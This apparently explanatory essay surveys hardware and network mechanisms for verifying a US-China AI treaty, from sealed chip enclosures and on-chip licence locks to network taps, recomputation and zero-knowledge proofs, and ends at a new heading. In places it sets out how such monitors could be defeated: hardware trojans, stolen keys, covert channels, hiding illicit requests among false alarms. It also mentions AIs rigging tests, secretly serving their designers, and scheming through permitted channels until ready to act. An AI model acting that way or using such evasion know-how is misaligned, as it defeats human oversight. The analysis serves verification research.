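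### A sealed box around a general chip

In Appendix S of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss how America and China could verify an agreement. The AIs in the scenario have a plan "along the lines of FlexHEGs", short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure box would hold an ordinary AI chip and a device that checks whether the chip's work complies with the agreed policy. The AIs are confident that this could work if each side lets the other help design the devices, supervise their installation, and send regular inspectors. These are large concessions, since Beijing won't even share DeepCent-2's weights in June 2028.

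*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read every instruction and all the data going in and out. It can report on the chip's work without revealing the details, or block work that breaks a set of rules. Chipmakers keep the designs of their AI chips secret, but the guarantee processor is simple enough that its designers could publish its full design for both sides to examine.

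The enclosure is harder to get right. Its walls could contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. A battery could keep the sensors working if the owner cuts the power. If the device detects a break-in, it could send a surge of voltage through the chip, ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface, or trigger thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently and leave the chip unusable. Engineers could add the surge circuit to existing hardware, but antifuses have to be part of the chip's original design.

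A tamper-resistant box around a chip also has to let heat out. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and any opening that lets air or liquid through could also admit a probe. One idea is to force the air through metal-coated foam and use radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape. Another is to keep the coolant in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall of the box. A box around a whole rack of chips is quicker to design than one around each chip, but a single break-in exposes all of them, and a single failed part may force someone to open the box.

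In 2025 only four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for tamper protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although attackers had broken an older IBM model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures of the time. It does not estimate how much effort each device would take, which matters because a state that needs a month to open each box poses little threat to a treaty covering a million of them.

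This design makes the successor easy to update. The holders of the signing keys approve a new hash, and the guarantee processors install it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a processor block its AI chip unless it receives a signed update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

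A single guarantee processor is also a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the AI chip itself, each of which needs regular permission to keep working:

1. When the chip powers up, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use.
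3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as sending data left or right.

If even a few blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. This nearly reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this estimate looks tight. Makers of bank cards have found that protecting a circuit against attackers who measure its timing and power use takes extra space,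 and Petrie's estimate leaves little room for that.

Each superintelligence might also worry that the other had found a way to forge signatures. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. The factory gives this block 10,000 secret random bits and the authoriser keeps a copy. To renew the licence, the block specifies 50 positions and the authoriser supplies those bits. After about 100 renewals over five years, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. It would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which takes about 2²⁵, or 34 million, attempts. No mathematical discovery would reduce that number, and at one attempt per second, guessing would take about a year.

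However, a licence lets a chip perform a certain number of operations, whichever AI it is running. To enforce a treaty, the authoriser would have to grant licences only to chips that had attested to running Consensus-1, and enforcement would be only as reliable as the attestation. The blocks would make a chip stop working soon after it stopped proving its compliance.

Updating the successor requires no change to the blocks, because the authoriser keeps issuing licences. But anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could license any chip that relied on it, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all those chips. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. The design is mainly meant to defend against a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group trying to unlock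 at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its own possession as a more ambitious case.

### A model built into the circuit

Keys would be unnecessary if the chip could not load another model. In 2026 the start-up Taalas introduced the HC1, which has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, built into its circuits. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has about 53 billion transistors and generates almost 17,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second for each user. CNX Software (2026) reports that it is about ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, one of the fastest rivals. It also costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power.

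Hardwired chips are efficient because they don't have to move weights from memory to the circuits that multiply them, which takes much of an ordinary AI chip's time and energy. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that stores the weights in the shape of the metal wiring, and reports 5,555 times the throughput of an H100 and 1,047 times the energy efficiency. These figures are for a design, not a chip in use. The chipmaker AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to combine its hardwiring technology with AMD's own general AI chips (AMD, 2026).

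These companies' product comes closest to what the July bargain in *AI 2027* requires, though none of them is trying to enforce a treaty. An owner can't load Agent-5 onto a chip with Consensus-1's weights built into its circuits. The owner also can't use the chip to train a new AI, because training changes weights and the chip's weights are fixed.

The comparison has three limits. First, the HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and a superintelligence might have trillions. At the same density, a model with one trillion weights would fill 125 such chips, a modest number for a datacentre, though the chips would have to exchange data quickly. Second, the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the behaviour of the built-in model. An adapter could in principle turn a faithful AI into an unfaithful one, so a treaty chip would have to omit this feature or check a signature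 on every adapter, which would again require keys. Third, the advantage depends on fixing the weights. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes only a model's architecture, the pattern of calculations it performs, so that a new model with the same architecture needs no new chip. Such a chip would lose the advantage altogether, because it would also run the old AI if its architecture matched.

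The main drawback of hardwiring is that it makes the model hard to update. Chip factories print each layer of a chip through a stencil called a mask, and putting a new model on the HC1 changes the masks for only two metal layers. Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. Even at that speed, both countries would have to replace their chips again, under inspection, for every new version. A joint successor that upgraded very rarely, to protect its aims, could accept this.

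Hardwiring also makes the design easier to check. *Ankhdjet* (2026) presents an open-source tool that converts a model's weights into a chip layout, so anyone with the weights can regenerate the layout and compare. The tool works only for models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and for an older manufacturing process. Two rival AIs could each write such a tool, run it on the agreed weights and compare the results, much as in Wheeler's double-compiling.

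### Who could change the lock

| | Sealed box | Thousands of locks | Weights in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the hardware checks** | Any rule in the signed firmware, including which model loads | Whether the chip has a current licence | Nothing, since it can't load another model |
| **Updating the successor** | Sign a new hash | Keep issuing licences | Make and install new chips |
| **Who has control** | Whoever signs the rules | Whoever signs the licences | Whoever controls the masks and the factory |
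| **How an owner might cheat** | Open the box without triggering the sensors | Run another AI under a valid licence | Secretly make chips with another AI |

In the two designs that use keys, every way of sharing them has a drawback. If either government can sign alone, it can approve its old AI. If both must sign, either can veto an update. If licences also expire, either can shut down the other's datacentres by refusing to renew the licences. Its own datacentres would shut down too, but a country that relied less on AI might accept that in a crisis.

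The keys could instead belong to Consensus-1. This fits the slowdown ending, in which its duty to the treaty overrides any later order. But the lock would then keep out humans as firmly as the rival AI. In the race ending, where Consensus-1 secretly serves the two AIs that designed it, a government that discovered the deception could not run any other AI in its own datacentres.

A fourth possibility is for the parents to sign Consensus-1 together and then destroy the private key. Chips that needed no renewal would run it indefinitely and accept nothing else, as hardwired chips would, but without the two-month wait. Each parent would have to be sure that the other had kept no copy of the key. They could manage this by splitting the key from the start, so that each held only one part and signing required both. If either parent destroyed its part, nobody could sign again.

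### Tamper-evident chips and the right to look

*AI 2027* describes the new chips of August 2028 as tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves marks, like the broken seal on a jar. This is weaker protection than it may sound, because a government could expel the inspectors and then open its chips, leaving nobody to check for marks. A tamper-resistant chip is hard to interfere with, and a tamper-responsive chip disables itself when someone interferes with it.

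How much this matters depends on the kind of cheating. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to keep admitting inspectors, and the evidence will be there for them to find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest inspecting randomly chosen chips and pointing tamper-resistant cameras at the machines between visits. They would also have each chip log when its power was off and require the owner to explain those periods.

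Even so, a cheat's AI might win before anyone checks the seal. In April 2028 the copies of Safer-4 work at about 40 times human speed. At that speed, an AI could do about ten years of human thinking between inspections held three months apart.

If a government cheats openly, evidence of cheating adds nothing, because its treaty partner already knows. Expiring licences would help more. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, long enough to survive a broken network connection. A government that expelled the inspectors would have only a few days of computing left unless it could defeat a great many blocks. A treaty that combined seals with licences would expose secret cheating through inspections and make open cheating harder.

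Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspection, that evidence of tampering is the right standard to aim for. He distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware can stop them. Well-funded criminals could attack individual chips by measuring their power use or disturbing their voltage. States have laboratories that can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wires and edit its circuits with an ion beam, so no chip can be considered safe from them. But editing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for a state, and inspectors could find the traces.

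That last judgement is sound for 2026 but doubtful for the world of *AI 2027*. In its slowdown ending, factories directed by superintelligences are due to produce a million robots a month by mid-2028. By then, machines might routinely do work that now takes a skilled engineer days on a rare instrument. Editing a million chips would still take time and leave marks, but a treaty between superintelligences could not rely on the cost to prevent it.

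In 2025 academic researchers broke the protections of several commercial secure chips after gaining physical access to the machines. Chipmakers tend not to promise protection against such attacks, and Nvidia doesn't claim that its confidential computing resists sophisticated physical tampering. This is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building against outside attackers. Under a treaty, however, the party that might cheat owns the building. It can work on its chips in private for as long as it likes and ruin hundreds while learning how to break them.

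A chip's owner could extract its private key and sign reports that the chip is running Consensus-1 while it runs something else. Each chip should have its own key, listed in a register that both sides hold, so that a stolen key can fake only one chip's reports. A design flaw is worse because it may be exploitable on every chip at once. A treaty between states can therefore treat attestation only as useful evidence, which someone has to confirm on site by opening a random sample of the chips or by monitoring that doesn't rely on them.

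### Trusting the factory

A state can cheat more easily by building a weakness into chips than by attacking finished ones. A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a circuit, like a backdoor in software. It might make the chip skip the hash check when the chip receives a particular number. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, since one change at the factory can affect a whole production run.

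Inspectors can look for trojans by taking finished chips apart and comparing images of their circuits with the agreed design. This destroys the chips, so they can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000. If a factory slipped 1,000 chips with trojans into its output, each would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all of them would be left out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one.

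The odds depend heavily on how many chips the cheat needs:

| Doctored chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Inspectors also have to recognise the trojan in the chips they examine. If they miss it half the time, their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored chips falls from 63 to 39 per cent. If only 100 chips are doctored, inspectors would have to destroy about 3 per cent of all the chips to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a side that wants to run its old AI on a large scale, which takes thousands of chips, but a poor one against a side that wants to steal a copy of the successor's weights, for which a single doctored chip may be enough.

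Checking a sample of chips against the agreed design cannot reveal a weakness planted in the design itself, because the chips would match it. The worry has some precedent, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two US encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie think a joint design process would make planting a weakness much harder, provided that each side had to justify every choice to the other.

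They also suggest using each side's distrust as a safeguard. Every device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs ever differed. A trojan in one would then be useless without a matching trojan in the other. Either bloc could still sabotage the other's machines by making its own processor disagree. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent that, if the two sides could find someone else to make the processor. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be strong.

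*AI 2027* leaves out how inspectors would watch the factories, and Aarne and Petrie supply most of what is missing:

- Representatives of each bloc are in the factory at all times, along with cameras.
- The machines can print only the agreed design unless an international official unlocks them.
- Chips go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing by someone other than the manufacturer.
- They travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
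- Each buyer receives a random selection, so a cheat can't direct the doctored chips to its own datacentres.

A cheat would have to defeat all of these safeguards at once. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version would probably make the factory a less attractive target than the finished chips. That seems right for human cheats, but it is less certain when a superintelligence runs the factory, because the microscopes, cameras and random selection all depend on software. The parties would be wise to bring their own instruments and choose the random numbers jointly.

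Supervising the chip factories matters more to China than to America. As of 2023, three companies, based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated production of the most advanced chips, and in *AI 2027* China's own chips are about three years behind in 2026. Unless China has caught up by August 2028, it must either accept slower replacement chips or take them from factories within America's reach. Supervising those factories would be its main protection against hidden off-switches in the chips.

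### How much of this existed in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close each was to practical use. Some of them have versions at different stages:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections on site, monitoring of power use, records from cloud companies, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, registers of chips, attestation with existing commercial features |
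| Needs research and development | Attestation that withstands a state, FlexHEG, off-switches on the chip, counting a chip's operations |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties' signatures before a large training run, limits built into chips on how fast they can communicate |

He found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The lock on Consensus-1 would draw mainly on the two lower rows. Its checks would have to withstand attacks by a state. If the two sides shared the signing keys, the lock would also need something close to the joint signatures that Ansari calls speculative, which had no prototype.

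Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. In *AI 2027*, factories begin retooling a month after the deal. Superintelligences would design a chip much faster than people do, and Appendix S suggests that they had already planned something similar. The closest real precedent for that pace is Taalas, which needs two months to change two masks on a finished chip, whereas the superintelligences would have to invent a restriction that a rival superintelligence can't bypass.

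Location checks are among the more mature mechanisms. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the position further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

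American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to check where a chip goes after its sale. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the US government requires location trackers on all chips after the December 2027 talks fail. Trackers would help an inspector find a chip, but not identify the AI running on it.

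## Verifying AI agreements without replacing the chips

A lock like the one on Consensus-1 would take years to develop, and a treaty today would have to cover chips that are already running. Several groups are therefore working on ways to leave the chips unchanged and monitor the cables that connect them to the rest of the world. Cankaya describes one such design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published it in 2026 as a working draft, with an invitation for specialists to find mistakes.

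The design assumes two hostile states, each colluding with all of its own companies. The operator owns a datacentre and might cheat. The inspector wants to catch cheating but might also try to steal the operator's secrets. In a treaty between America and China, each country would operate its own datacentres and inspect the other's.

### From the cable to the verdict

The operator groups its AI chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred, and each pod can communicate with the outside only through a monitored optical cable. Checking then works as follows:

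1. A splitter, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together, copies the light in the cable to a device called a network tap.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends it to the inspector. The tap can't be reprogrammed and doesn't interpret the traffic, so it gives hackers very little to attack.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of what each stretch of it was, such as an answer to a user's question.
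4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching traffic and the details of how its chips generated it. The hashes stop it from substituting something more innocent.
5. This evidence goes into an isolated computing facility inside the operator's datacentre. Machines there run the declared model again on the same input and compare the output with the recorded one.
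6. Software checks whether the treaty allows the work, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
7. Only a short verdict leaves the facility.

Suppose a country claims to be running Consensus-1 but is running its old AI. The recorded answers came from the old AI, so they won't match Consensus-1's answers when the facility asks it the same questions. If the country declares the old AI instead, the inspector will see that it isn't on the approved list. If the country declares nothing, the inspector will have unexplained hashes.

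This system can only report that a forbidden AI ran, perhaps days afterwards. It can't stop one from running. Cankaya accepts this because the design targets a cheat who has to stay hidden. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell showed how to reason about such an opponent. The threat of exposure deters cheating when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the gain. If a country would gain 5 by cheating and lose 100 if exposed, any chance of detection above 5 per cent is enough. The argument fails if the cheat could win outright before anyone responded, because exposure would then carry no penalty.

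### Machines that only one side trusts

If both sides relied on the same chip, each would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in it. Researchers have made hardware trojans by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya recommends that each side instead trust only the processors it made itself, and that both trust a few parts simple enough to examine, such as glass splitters and cables that carry light in only one direction.

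For example, the inspector supplies a tap, so the operator may worry that it will send out stolen data disguised as hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can compute the hashes itself and compare. The timing of the tap's signals might still carry a hidden message, so the operator's equipment receives each signal and resends it on a separate schedule. The inspector could then suspect the operator of altering the hashes before passing them on. Another splitter sends the outgoing signal back to the inspector's device, which compares it with the original.

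The isolated facility uses the same principle. The operator, the inspector and a third party each supply it with at least one small cluster of machines. All the clusters receive the same evidence, and the facility releases a verdict only if they all agree. A compromised machine could still leak one bit of information each time it forced a disagreement, so the two sides would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

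Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, and the inspector may not be able to make its own. Cankaya proposes rerunning the model on an untrusted chip, controlled by a small device that the inspector does trust. The device gives the chip the input but withholds the operator's claimed output, so a corrupt chip can't fake a match. The device then compares the two outputs itself.

None of this works if the operator can lay an extra cable or set up a radio link. Guards and cameras have to monitor who enters, sensors have to detect radio signals and sound, and inspectors have to examine randomly chosen equipment. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for such protection would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the cluster. Cankaya expects verification to be politically acceptable if its total cost is below 10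 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.

The protection should keep hidden channels below about a kilobit per second, though it doesn't have to block every hidden signal. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to steal a trillion weights of one byte each. But a description of a clever training method might fill only a few pages and could leak in minutes. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection around the isolated facility, where the inspector's machines handle the operator's secrets. This should be easier than protecting a whole datacentre, since the facility might fill only three racks.

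### How few checks are enough

The facility can be small because it checks only a sample, much as inspectors would test a sample of a factory's chips for trojans. If a share c of all workloads is illicit and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

For example, if 1 per cent of workloads are illicit, 300 checks have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all.

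| Random checks | 1% illicit | 0.1% illicit | 0.01% illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The total number of workloads doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks are as likely to detect a given rate of cheating across a whole country's datacentres as in one small datacentre. The chance of detection also rises over time. If a country cheats on 0.01 per cent of workloads, an inspector who makes 1,000 checks a day has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it on the first day, but a 95 per cent chance within a month.

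However, the formula limits the share of work that is illicit, not the amount. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent is 17 million requests. A country that wanted 1,000 secret answers about how to win a war could hide them in one day's traffic. With 3,000 checks, the inspector's chance of finding any of them would be less than 0.02 per cent. Sampling is therefore better suited to catching a large training run, which takes an enormous amount of computing, than a few valuable requests.

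False alarms are another difficulty. If 0.1 per cent of workloads are illicit and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones, 1,000 checks will produce about one real alarm and ten false ones. Readers of the LessWrong version of Cankaya's draft argued that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the inspector learned to ignore them.

This problem is more serious when AI agents have to judge what a piece of work was for than when machines only have to compare hashes to check that a model is on the approved list. Cankaya wants the two sides to study typical false alarms in advance and agree on an investigation procedure that always ends by identifying either a fault or a cheat, but the draft doesn't yet contain one.

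### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is simplest if running a model twice gives exactly the same output. But AI chips round their results, and the order of a calculation can affect the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its answer then changes too.

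One solution is to tolerate small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), the inspector reruns the declared model and measures how far the results are from the recorded output. The inspector then uses a statistical test to judge whether harmless rounding could explain the gap, or whether the operator must have changed something, such as the weights or the numerical precision. However, a cheating operator can hide messages in whatever differences the test allows.

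*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors can demand an exact match. Common software for running models gives the same result under the same conditions if it avoids operations whose outcome depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The operator must record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips and how many requests each step handled together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

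With this information, Cankaya reproduced the original results bit for bit in software that imitated several types of Nvidia chip, so an inspector wouldn't need the same hardware as the operator. The rounding errors help, because they can be used to identify the equipment that made them. But the demonstration used a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and Cankaya had not optimised the imitation for speed.

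AI developers can also write their software to give identical results under all conditions, and this seems to slow it only slightly. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports a slowdown of 5 per cent, and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek describes its own as minimal.

Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a single unrepeatable component anywhere in the system would prevent a match. After Cankaya replied, the reader withdrew the objection for inference but not for training, in which each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first, and auditing finished models until a method for verifying training is ready. Auditors would then have the same trouble finding hidden behaviour as those who searched for planted aims.

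### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Recomputation puts the operator's weights in the same room as the inspector's machines. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would avoid this. The operator could use one to show that a recorded answer came from the weights it had committed to, without letting any of the inspector's devices handle those weights.

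Such proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself should take that chip less than a second. In a separate experiment on tiny models, proving a calculation took more than a million times as long as doing it.

Sampling could make even this practical. At 803 seconds per proof, ten chips can make about 1,100 proofs a day. If all of them succeed, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.28 per cent of the day's work was illicit. Ten chips are 0.005 per cent of the fleet in Cankaya's example. Cankaya extrapolates that each proof would take about ten times as much computation for a model 100 times as large.

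Zero-knowledge proofs have other problems even if the amount of computation they require is acceptable. The proofs work with whole numbers, so their results can differ slightly from the chip's, and reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Most systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which the developer may also want to keep secret. Some zero-knowledge systems have also had bugs that would let a dishonest operator prove false statements.

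Progress has been quick, however. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting, work over the past two years has made it increasingly plausible that real-time proofs for the leading models will arrive in the coming years. Proofs of training are less advanced, since existing systems handle only inference and light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion weights.

### What the pilots have found

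Engineers already have much of the equipment for taps. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades, and that these can handle the fastest current network links. It is less clear whether splitters would work on the links inside a cluster, which carry far more data than the cable leading out of it.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that are testing verification on real machines. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but the article gives no results from it. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms. That team controls the test plan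 and publishes both failures and successes.

Amodo Design has also tested memory wiping, with discouraging results so far. Wiping is meant to remove anything an operator has hidden inside a rack, such as a half-trained model. The inspector fills the rack's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it on a short deadline. A machine that had kept something else would be missing some of the random data and would fail the check. In the firm's first test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The storage drives cause much of the delay. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's fast memory alone would take tens of minutes, so operators could speed up the process by keeping the drives outside the racks.

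Lawfare reports on a different kind of demonstration, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how the parties to an agreement could jointly inspect the code that does the checking. The parties can write this code to retain only what the check requires, whereas a human inspector remembers everything he or she sees. They would still have to make sure the machines were running it.

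David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concluded on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacentres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then let the datacentres switch back on. On this view, governments could sign a treaty before the tools were finished, but it would cost them much more.

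### Several weak checks instead of one strong one

Taps and recomputation cover only part of what a treaty has to verify. Each country needs to know that the other's declared AI work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the other is not secretly doing large-scale work in a known or hidden datacentre. To check this, states could build six largely independent layers of verification. If each layer had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶).

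That figure depends on the layers failing independently, but a superintelligence trying to cheat would look for a weakness that defeated several at once. Amodo Design recommends combining technical tools with intelligence work, audits and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers become less useful as AI takes over the work, because fewer people can notice a violation.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify agreements, but considers AI outside large datacentres too. Detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI would be much harder to verify, especially in sensitive areas such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Harack thinks research and government policy could improve the prospects for verification in the near term by reducing costs and security concerns.

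This limit would matter in the world of *AI 2027*, where both countries build huge numbers of robots and weapons. Inspectors can tap a datacentre's cable, but not every drone. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches to verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research and testing.

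### A deal that humans verify

*AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a deal between America and China that relies on this kind of monitoring. When the group, AI Futures Project, launched the scenario in July 2026, it wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the story without the deal. It also wrote that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction.

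Scott Alexander, who also wrote parts of the new scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large datacentres, which are hard to hide. The group expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finally, the countries move the chips they have found to licensed datacentres that both can audit. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

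The plan combines recomputation with memory wipes and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. To train a model, racks of chips normally send each other huge updates over a fast internal network. The plan would physically remove this network from datacentres that only run finished models. Inspectors would also have to limit the slower network that carries questions and answers. Each rack needs only a few megabytes a second for that traffic. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

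A cheat could use a training method that exchanges much less data. Researchers trained a 72-billion-weight model with one such method, which compresses the updates 146-fold and sends them once every 30 steps. If it worked equally well for a trillion weights, the limit would slow training only about tenfold. But these limits are worth having even if they only slow a cheat down, because they are cheap and reveal no secrets.

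In *AI 2027*, the AIs that design the treaty are already too clever for people to check. In the newer plan, people install the monitors before any AI can rig them the way DeepCent-2 may have rigged its tests. They also don't have to build a permanently loyal successor.

The plan also deals with Fearon's commitment problem differently. The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, so neither should expect the other to pull far ahead. But the deal is reversible, so it still relies on each country fearing the other's response to a breach.

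The plan would require large sacrifices, especially from America. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. According to Friedman, the plan's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo defends the delay as a way to gain time to solve alignment and avoid concentrating power in a few hands.

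### How much trust remains

Alexander calls the deal trustless, meaning that cheating should be impossible and both sides should gain even if each expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Friedman replies that the countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying violations and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to spy.

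Cankaya's design addresses part of this. Neither side has to trust the other's monitoring hardware if each can check its output, and the isolated facility makes spying harder. But the design doesn't help with the initial declarations. When a reader pointed out that a state could build datacentres the inspector didn't know about, Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as outside the scope of the draft. A tap also can't settle a dispute over what counts as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing, but gives them no procedure for making decisions about it.

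Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Better taps can't solve this, because it is the commitment problem that a joint successor is meant to solve.

The team behind the plan concedes some of the practical criticism. According to Friedman, the team's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, hidden channels and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Another critic warned that recomputation would probably leak secret algorithms and users' private information. A team member agreed that this was a potential problem, but replied that the plan's default version would make most of this material public anyway. That reply addresses the concern about algorithms better than the one about private information. In its postscript,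 the team asks critics to judge the plan against real alternatives.

### What recomputation can't show

If a system like Cankaya's worked as intended, an inspector would know, to within a small margin, which models had run on the monitored chips and what their inputs and outputs were. That could be enough to enforce a ban on training new models or running unapproved ones. The inspector would also know whether both countries' monitored datacentres had switched to Consensus-1.

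Verification would not show what Consensus-1 wanted. If Consensus-1 lied to a government, recomputation would confirm only that Consensus-1 had produced the lie. A reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that an AI could scheme through permitted channels, and its traffic would then pass every technical check. The prospect of exposure might not deter such an AI either, if it expected to have won by then. Software that reads the sampled answers might flag a suspicious one, but not if the AI behaved well until it was ready to act.

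## Cheating during the swap or with hidden datacentres

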